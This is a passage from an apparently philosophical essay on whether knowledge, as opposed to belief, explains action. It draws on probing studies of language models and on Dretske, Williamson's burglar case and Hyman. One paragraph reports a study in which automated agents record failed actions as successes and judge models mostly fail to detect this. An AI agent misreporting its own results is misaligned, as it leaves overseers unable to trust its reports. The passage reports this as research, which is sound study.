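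Part of the explanation is that a probe can find the right answer in features that have little effect on the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in the model Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's activity into many features and compared those that mattered most to the probe with those that mattered most to the model's output. Only about 12% overlapped. Switching off the shared features changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

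This limits what we can conclude when intervening along a probe's direction has no effect. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) trained a probe that could tell true premises from false ones in Minerva-7B with 77% accuracy, but intervening along the probe's direction gave no control over whether the model repeated the falsehood. Directions found by another method did give control. So the model's output depended on something related to the falsehood, but not on the signal the probe had picked up.

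In other cases, the right information is present and the model still gives the wrong answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested small language models on counting the items in a list. In Llama-3.2-1B, probes could recover the correct count at every layer. In the middle and later layers, the probes were more precise for lists that repeated one item, which the model miscounted, than for lists of different items, which it counted correctly. In one example, the correct answer, "10", was among the model's five most likely answers in the last layers, but "8" ranked higher.

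*Claim Laundering* (2026) found a similar gap in models that judge whether an automated agent's action worked, when the agent itself records it as a success. The score is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen failure and a randomly chosen success in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On phone tasks, the models scored only 0.51 to 0.61, while probes of their internal activity scored 0.77 to 0.80. The comparison isn't exact, because the probes' scores also include cases where the agent didn't record a success. The paper adds that a successful probe doesn't show how a model uses the information or why it relies on the record instead.

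These networks resemble the ship's chart, except that a researcher has read them. The researcher trained the probe with the correct answers and so can now act on the information. For the network to act on it, some part of the network would have to read the same signal.

### What it takes for a network to represent something

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has combined these tests into a definition. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), she proposed three criteria in 2023. A pattern of activity in a network represents a property when

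1. the pattern carries information about the property;
2. the network uses this information to perform its task;
3. the pattern can misrepresent the property.

Probes test the first criterion and interventions test the second. The third requires a looser notion of information than Dretske's. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, on Dretske's notion, a state could never misrepresent if it represented only the information it carried. Probes avoid this problem because they need only a statistical connection.

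By these criteria, BERT doesn't represent phrase boundaries in its last layer when the words are visible, because it doesn't use that information there. Perhaps it does represent them when the words are hidden. *Representation in large language models* objects to making representation depend on the task, since an explanation is more useful if it applies to many tasks. It also rejects the third criterion, because neither representing nor misrepresenting something explains success or failure by itself. The first objection has some force, but the experiments show that the same information can matter for one task and not for another, which is a reason to consider the task.

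Harding's criteria define representation, which, unlike knowledge, can be false. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, asked what it would take for a language model to know something. They surveyed 105 people about five definitions of knowledge. About half of the respondents were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists.

| Definition of knowledge | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
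|---|---|---|
| True belief that fits with the rest of what one believes | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Something basic that can't be defined by belief | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Belief that comes from intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

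The last definition is the closest to a use condition, and it was unpopular with philosophers. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their question put people off, since it may have suggested that all knowledge has to serve a practical goal. The survey offered no tracking condition and no condition that mentions information. 11% of the philosophers said that language models know things now, compared with 34% of the computer scientists. More thought that such models could know things in theory, with 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists saying so.

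Fierro and colleagues also show that the definitions can give different results for the same model. When asked, Llama-3-8B answered that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. These answers contradict each other, so by the first definition the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does know by the second, because it gave a sound explanation when asked, and by the fifth, because its related answers are mostly right. The first verdict seems harsh, since many people who know what a platypus is would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't.

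In these tests, a model believes an answer if it gives that answer more confidence than the alternatives. So when Llama-3.2-1B answers "8" for a list of ten items, it doesn't believe that there are ten and therefore can't know it, no matter how clearly its internal activity encodes the correct number.

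## Whether the tie to the fact helps explain the action

Even when a system acts on a state that carries information about a fact, the information may not help explain the action. Suppose the gardener connects the heater to lamp B. The heater runs on the 20 frosty nights and also on the mild night with the bag of ice, because its relay responds only to the current. On the frosty nights, the frost is a cause of the heating, since it lit the lamp. But the lamp's general tie to frost seems to have no effect on the heater. Moses's theorem about preconditions doesn't help here, because it concerns what a machine must know when it acts, not why it acts.

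Dretske took this worry seriously. *It Is What You Think* quotes his comparison with a brick that breaks a window. It makes no difference to the window that the brick came from Hoboken, and it may make as little difference to a person's movements that the states that cause them are beliefs and desires.

### Causes inside the head

Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on knowledge and psychological explanation*, set out the argument as many philosophers have applied it to knowledge:

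1. To explain an action psychologically, we have to cite a state that has the power to cause it.
2. A state's causal powers depend only on what is present where the causing happens. Colin McGinn compares brains in this respect to billiard balls.
3. A person knows that there is frost only if there is frost, and the frost is not in her head.
4. So her knowing that there is frost can't be what explains her action.

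Jerry Fodor concluded that there can't be a psychology of knowledge, and Stephen Stich that what knowledge adds to belief is "psychologically irrelevant".

The argument also threatens explanations that cite belief, because what a belief is about can depend on the outside world. If another species that looked just like tigers had evolved in their place, people with brains exactly like ours would have beliefs about that species and none about tigers. Magnus and Cohen describe a common defense of these explanations. It divides a belief into a representation in the head, which causes the action, and the representation's meaning, which may depend on the surroundings. The belief then explains the action because its inner part causes it. We can divide knowledge too, but its inner part is just the belief, perhaps together with its justification. Citing knowledge therefore adds nothing to an explanation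 that cites belief, and we can cite knowledge less often, since people also act on false beliefs.

Williamson replies that the actions we want to explain usually involve the outside world as well. When we ask why Napoleon invaded Russia, we aren't asking about the movements of his muscles. Williamson also points out that nobody has explained what it takes for two people to share the inner part of a belief about tigers, given that their brains differ in many ways. These are good reasons not to restrict psychology to what is in the head, but they don't establish what the tie between a state and a fact contributes to explaining an action.

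### Why the state causes the movement

Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that a state's local properties move the body, while its tie to the fact explains why the state has that effect. He distinguished two kinds of cause. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004), he describes a *triggering cause* as an event or condition that an effect regularly follows. A *structuring cause* is whatever makes the trigger produce that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

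A thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The drop in temperature triggers the heating, but the bending strip turns on the furnace rather than, say, the doorbell because somebody connected it to the furnace. She chose the strip because its shape indicates the temperature. If it had responded only to humidity, she would have used something else. So the strip's tie to temperature helps explain why its bending turns on the furnace, even though the furnace responds only to current.

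However, this explanation depends on what the installer believed. She would have connected the strip the same way if she had been wrong about what it indicated. Dretske therefore needed cases in which the tie shapes a system even if nobody knows about it, and he found them in learning.

Suppose a rat gets food whenever it presses a lever while a tone is sounding, and at no other time. The tone sounds a fifth of the time. One state of the rat's brain, C, occurs only with the tone, while another, D, occurs at random. At first the rat presses the lever now and then in either state. Every press in state C brings food, but only about one in five presses in state D does. If food strengthens the connection between pressing and the state the rat was in, C will come to cause pressing much more reliably than D. C's physical properties alone don't explain this, because if the nerves from the rat's ears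 had produced D instead of C, D would have become the cause of pressing.

On Dretske's account, learning *recruited* C as a cause of pressing because C indicated the tone. C thereby acquired the function of indicating the tone, which makes it something like a belief. The explanation still applies if C later occurs by mistake and the rat presses the lever in silence, because it depends on the tie between C and the tone during training. The account therefore gives a role to belief, whether true or false, but no special role to knowledge.

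### Objections from the past

Critics object that training explains, at most, why the rat tends to press the lever when it hears the tone, not why it presses the lever this afternoon. Dretske's reply depends on identifying the rat's behavior with the whole process in which its internal state C makes its paw move. Training does explain why C has that effect.

This explanation works well for habits but less well for new beliefs. If the gardener reads on a notice that her train leaves from platform 9 today, she walks to platform 9. She may never have had this belief before, in which case no earlier success can have connected it with walking there. A defender would have to explain her walk through older beliefs and concepts that learning did shape, such as her concept of a platform.

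The need for a history also leads to a strange result. Suppose lightning struck a swamp and happened to assemble an exact duplicate of the trained rat. (The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined such a duplicate of himself, now known as Swampman.) The duplicate would press the lever when the tone sounds, as the original does. But it has never learned anything, so its state C has no function, and on Dretske's theory it has no beliefs. Dretske accepted this and held that its movements have a different explanation. His position is consistent, since a ditch that a farmer dug and one that a flood carved can carry water in the same way and still exist for different reasons. But the difference doesn't matter for predicting what the two rats will do next. It also wouldn't last long, because if the duplicate keeps getting food for pressing with the tone, the tie soon helps to explain why the connection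 persists.

One can also doubt whether the tie played any part in the original training. Food strengthened the connection because C and the tone occurred together, and it would have done so even if they had occurred together by chance. The best reply is that they were very unlikely to keep occurring together by chance. If C were unrelated to the tone, the probability that the tone would be sounding on all 20 occasions when C occurred would be 0.2 to the power 20, or about 1 in 95 trillion. So the tie explains why C and the tone occurred together, and this explains why C now causes pressing.

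It is harder to show that what C *means* explains the pressing because, as with the bacteria's magnets, the history doesn't determine exactly what C is supposed to indicate. If the loudspeaker vibrates whenever the tone sounds, the training would have had the same effect whether C represents the tone or the vibration.

### The burglar

Williamson (2000) argues in *A State of Mind*, a chapter of *Knowledge and Its Limits*, that knowing is itself a mental state, whereas true belief is a mental state combined with a fact about the world. Later in the book, he argues that knowledge sometimes explains an action better than true belief does.

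A burglar searches a house all night, although staying longer raises his risk of discovery. Williamson suggests that he does so because he knew when he entered that there was a diamond in the house. If he had only had a true belief, it might have come from hearing that there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. He would then probably have given up after looking under the bed. So he is more likely to search all night if he knows that there is a diamond than if he has a true belief that is not knowledge.

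We can illustrate this with invented figures for 200 burglars who all enter the house correctly believing that it contains a diamond.

| On entering | Burglars | Still believe it at dawn | Search all night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know there is a diamond | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Believe it truly without knowing | 100 | 40 | 40 |

Knowing raises the chance of an all-night search from 40% to 95%. But Jens Kipper objected in 2018 that *continuous belief*, a belief that lasts the whole night, predicts the search even better. In the table, everyone who keeps the belief stays and everyone who loses it leaves, so the correlation with searching is 1 for continuous belief, compared with about 0.59 for initial knowledge. Among those who keep the belief, the ones who knew at the start are no more likely to stay. Kipper argued that continuous belief also predicts the search better than continuous *knowledge*,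 because a burglar can lose his knowledge but keep his belief.

Logins, in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors* (2021), replies that Williamson asked what about the initial situation led to the search, and that a state can accompany an action without causing it, as when someone digests his lunch throughout an afternoon walk. The comparison seems unfair to Kipper, since a burglar's belief at three in the morning plausibly does keep him searching. Logins argues more convincingly that Kipper's argument would also rule out explanations that cite what the burglar *believed* or wanted when he entered. We accept such explanations, just as we accept that frost made the heater run even though the current came later and predicts the heating better.

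### Beliefs that survive the night

Magnus and Cohen propose that a belief that will survive scrutiny explains the burglar's search. Logins replies that if this just means a stubborn belief, it doesn't cover all the cases, because many people who know something would change their minds if they found strong evidence against it. And if it means a belief that is securely connected to the truth, whatever the burglar might discover, it sounds like another name for knowledge.

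McGlynn (2008) quotes Williamson's general method for answering proposals to replace "knows" with something else. If the substitute isn't equivalent to "knows", we look for a case in which the difference affects what the person does. One such substitute is true belief that doesn't rest on anything false. A burglar with such a belief that there is a diamond in the house might still give it up if the house contained misleading evidence he was likely to find, such as a forged receipt for the diamond's sale.

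However, a belief can last all night without being stubborn or securely connected to the truth. Suppose the owner's brother lies to the burglar that there is a diamond in the house, and by coincidence there is one. The burglar doesn't know that there is a diamond, but he will search until dawn because nothing in the house would expose the lie. A belief based on evidence that nothing he finds will overturn is therefore different from knowledge, and it may predict the search better. It could pick out all 135 burglars in the table who stay. Williamson's recipe can show that a substitute has different effects from knowledge, but that difference doesn't make the substitute a worse explanation.

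More fundamentally, Logins argues that knowledge should explain more than mere true belief because it is more resilient to contrary evidence. He imagines two groups of burglars who correctly believe that there is a diamond, but find an empty safe. The groups are alike except that those in the second don't know that there is a diamond, perhaps because they formed their beliefs by an unsafe method. He expects more burglars in the second group to give up. But if the two groups have the same evidence and temperament, it is hard to see why they would react differently. If the second group's evidence is weaker, that explains why more of them leave, without appealing to knowledge.

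### Changes that the burglar doesn't notice

In 2007, Bernard Molyneux varied the case in two ways. In one version, somebody takes the diamond away just before the burglar arrives. In the other, a physical duplicate with no history replaces the burglar on the way. Molyneux holds that the duplicate can't have thoughts about that particular house, and so doesn't know there is a diamond in it. Yet all three burglars search all night, so knowledge doesn't seem to explain the search. *reply to holmen on williamson* (2009) gives a similar case in which a very improbable quantum event makes the burglar's belief false without changing how convinced he is or what he does.

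Bricker, in *Knowledge as a (non-factive) mental state*, considers a burglar who knows that a diamond is in the house. When somebody removes the diamond out of his sight, he immediately stops knowing that it is there, but he acts exactly as before until he finds evidence that it is gone or gives up his belief for another reason. If losing the knowledge makes no difference to what he does, it is hard to see how having it made a difference.

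Logins replies that Williamson needs knowledge to explain only some actions, so it doesn't matter that other burglars do the same thing without it. That answers the demand for one explanation of every similar search. But Molyneux's cases also vary the tie to the fact while keeping everything else the same, and they suggest that the tie makes no difference to the search itself.

Whether the fact holds can affect the outcome of an action. The burglar can't steal a diamond that has gone, however long he searches. The heater runs on the night with the bag of ice, but it can save the seedlings from frost only on frosty nights. A single success may need only a true belief, or no belief at all, but the lamp's tie to frost explains why running the heater when the lamp is on helps night after night.

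### Taking offence, and predicting what people will do

In another of Williamson's examples, a visitor knocks and you don't answer. He will probably take offence if he knows you are in, but if he merely has a true belief that you are, he is more likely to conclude that you are out. Logins observes that knowledge here explains an emotion, not an action, so it might have effects of this kind even if belief explained everything people do. The philosopher Robert Gordon held that nobody can be angry *that* something is so without knowing it.

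Other philosophers deny that the tie to the fact helps explain the action. A visitor who wrongly thinks you are hiding upstairs can be as furious as one who is right. We wouldn't say the mistaken visitor is angry that you are ignoring him, because you aren't, but this may reflect only how we describe anger, not what causes it.

Some defenders of Williamson appeal to how people predict one another's behavior. Logins cites an experiment by Turri in which participants judged whether a woman would say that a man was in an apartment. Their predictions matched their judgments about whether she knew he was there more closely than their judgments about whether she believed it. Jennifer Nagel argued in 2013 that predictions based on what people know are generally more accurate, because working through everything they might believe takes more effort.

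Bricker, in *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)*, reports his own study, in which people took about as long to judge what someone knew as to judge what that person believed. This counts against the idea that people first identify a belief and then check whether it meets further conditions. But Bricker doubts that we can conclude what knowledge is from accurate predictions, as Nagel does. His doubt seems justified, since people also predict sunsets accurately by thinking of the sun as moving across the sky. Bricker relies on a different principle, that when our judgments reflect the structure of knowledge, so do the brain processes behind them.

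### The ability to be guided by facts

John Hyman argued in *How Knowledge Works* (1999) that knowledge is an ability. On his account, someone who knows that there is frost can be guided by that fact, meaning it can be her reason for doing something. "Doing" includes believing, wanting and doubting, so a gardener too ill to leave her bed can still use the fact as a reason to worry about her seedlings.

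Hyman distinguishes being guided by a fact from acting in a way that merely fits it. Suppose the man with the stopped clock sees that it shows noon and leaves to catch a train. It happens to be noon, but that isn't why he leaves, since he is guided only by his belief that it is noon.

The account also avoids the argument about local causes, because an ability isn't another event that has to move the body. If someone orders a meal in French, her ability to speak French helps explain what she says, while her nerves and muscles still cause her tongue to move.

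Hyman's account differs from the use condition because an ability can exist without being exercised. A navigator who has memorized a chart knows the coast even if he never sails again. The unread chart on the sunken ship gives nobody such an ability. Like Hyman, Stalnaker did not require actual action, only a disposition to act, but he was defining belief, which can be false.

It is hard to say what guidance is. If it only means that an action depends on a fact through a reliable state, then frost can guide the greenhouse heater. If it means acting for a reason, we may have to appeal to knowledge of a fact to explain how that fact can be someone's reason, which would make the account circular.

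### Whether use belongs in the definition

The use condition requires only that a system's actions depend on its state. If the argument about local causes is right, a system can meet this condition even though the state's tie to the fact doesn't help explain what the system does. Someone could still include use in the definition of knowledge, but not on the grounds that knowledge explains actions in a way that belief doesn't.

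In Dretske's theory, use is part of what makes a state a belief, so knowledge requires use only because it requires belief. A belief doesn't have to affect behavior on every occasion, so a gardener who sees the frost and goes back to sleep still knows about it.

Williamson doesn't include use in his account of knowledge, since he doesn't think knowledge can be defined in terms of anything more basic. In his later work, knowledge is what practical reasoning starts from when all goes well, but a person can know many things that she never reasons from. His explanation of the burglar's search also requires knowledge and action to be separate, because knowing about the diamond could hardly explain the search if it partly consisted in searching.

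Hyman holds that being able to use a fact is part of knowing it. Actually using the fact is only a sign that someone knows it, just as ordering a meal in French is a sign that someone can speak the language.
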